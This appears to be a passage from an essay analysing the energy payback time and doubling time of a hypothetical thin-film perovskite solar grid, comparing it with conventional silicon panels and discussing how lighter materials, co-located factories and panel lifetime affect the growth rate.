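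With the capital of today's industries instead, the doubling time rises to 32 days, partly because this counts suppliers that the minimal design wouldn't need. The growth equation gives 32 days if K is about 1,700 square days. With that K, cutting the grid's payback time to 3.4 days would reduce the doubling time only to 30 days, or to 18 days if K also fell to a third of that value. Saving energy in the grid's own materials helps less when the factories are heavier.

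Nobody has built the system, and some of its parts have run for far less than a year. The batteries depend on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Perovskite cells of this kind have reached 28 per cent efficiency in the laboratory, but manufacturers don't yet make them at scale. The person who cross-posted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his analyses show rapid growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The same seems true of the grid design, since the calculation assumes that every part works.

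### Thinner equipment against better processes

Going from today's panels to Binder's grid cuts the payback time from about a year to 10.4 days, a factor of 35, even though his grid includes batteries and a long power line. Nearly all of that gain comes from using less material. Making the grid's materials with the minimum energy would cut the payback time by a further factor of three.

A square metre of the silicon wafers in today's panels weighs about 300 grams and takes 51 kilowatt-hours to make. A square metre of Binder's film weighs 100 grams, including the plastic, and takes 1.1 kilowatt-hours with today's processes. Even at the thermodynamic minimum for silicon, with none lost as sawdust, the wafers would take 2.6 kilowatt-hours, more than twice as much as the film.

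The film design uses about 4 grams of silicon per square metre of panel, all of it in the power converters, so purifying silicon with less energy would hardly affect its doubling time. Aluminium becomes the largest item instead, because of the power lines. Moving the factories next to the panels removes most of that aluminium and cuts the doubling time from 13 to 7.3 days. That is a larger gain than making every material at the floor with K unchanged, and it requires no new chemistry, though the ore has to travel further.

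Thinning also has limits. The perovskite layers already absorb about 99 per cent of the usable light in one pass, and thinner layers would let more of it through. The plastic sheets account for about half of the energy needed to make the panel, but they must be thick enough to survive handling and a year of sun. Thinner cables would waste more electricity as heat, so the grid would need more panels.

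A one-year panel life barely slows a fast-growing industry. If the grid doubles every 13 days, it doubles 28 times before the first panels wear out, so replacing them takes a negligible share of its output. Even if growth stopped, replacing everything once a year would use only about 3 per cent of the energy supply. Over its one-year life, the film grid returns 35 times the energy used to make it. A conventional panel that recovers its energy in one year and lasts 25 returns 25 times, which is not much less, but it takes 25 years to do so. Lifetime energy return, the quantity in Lemoine's condition for growth, is therefore a poor guide to how fast an industry can grow.
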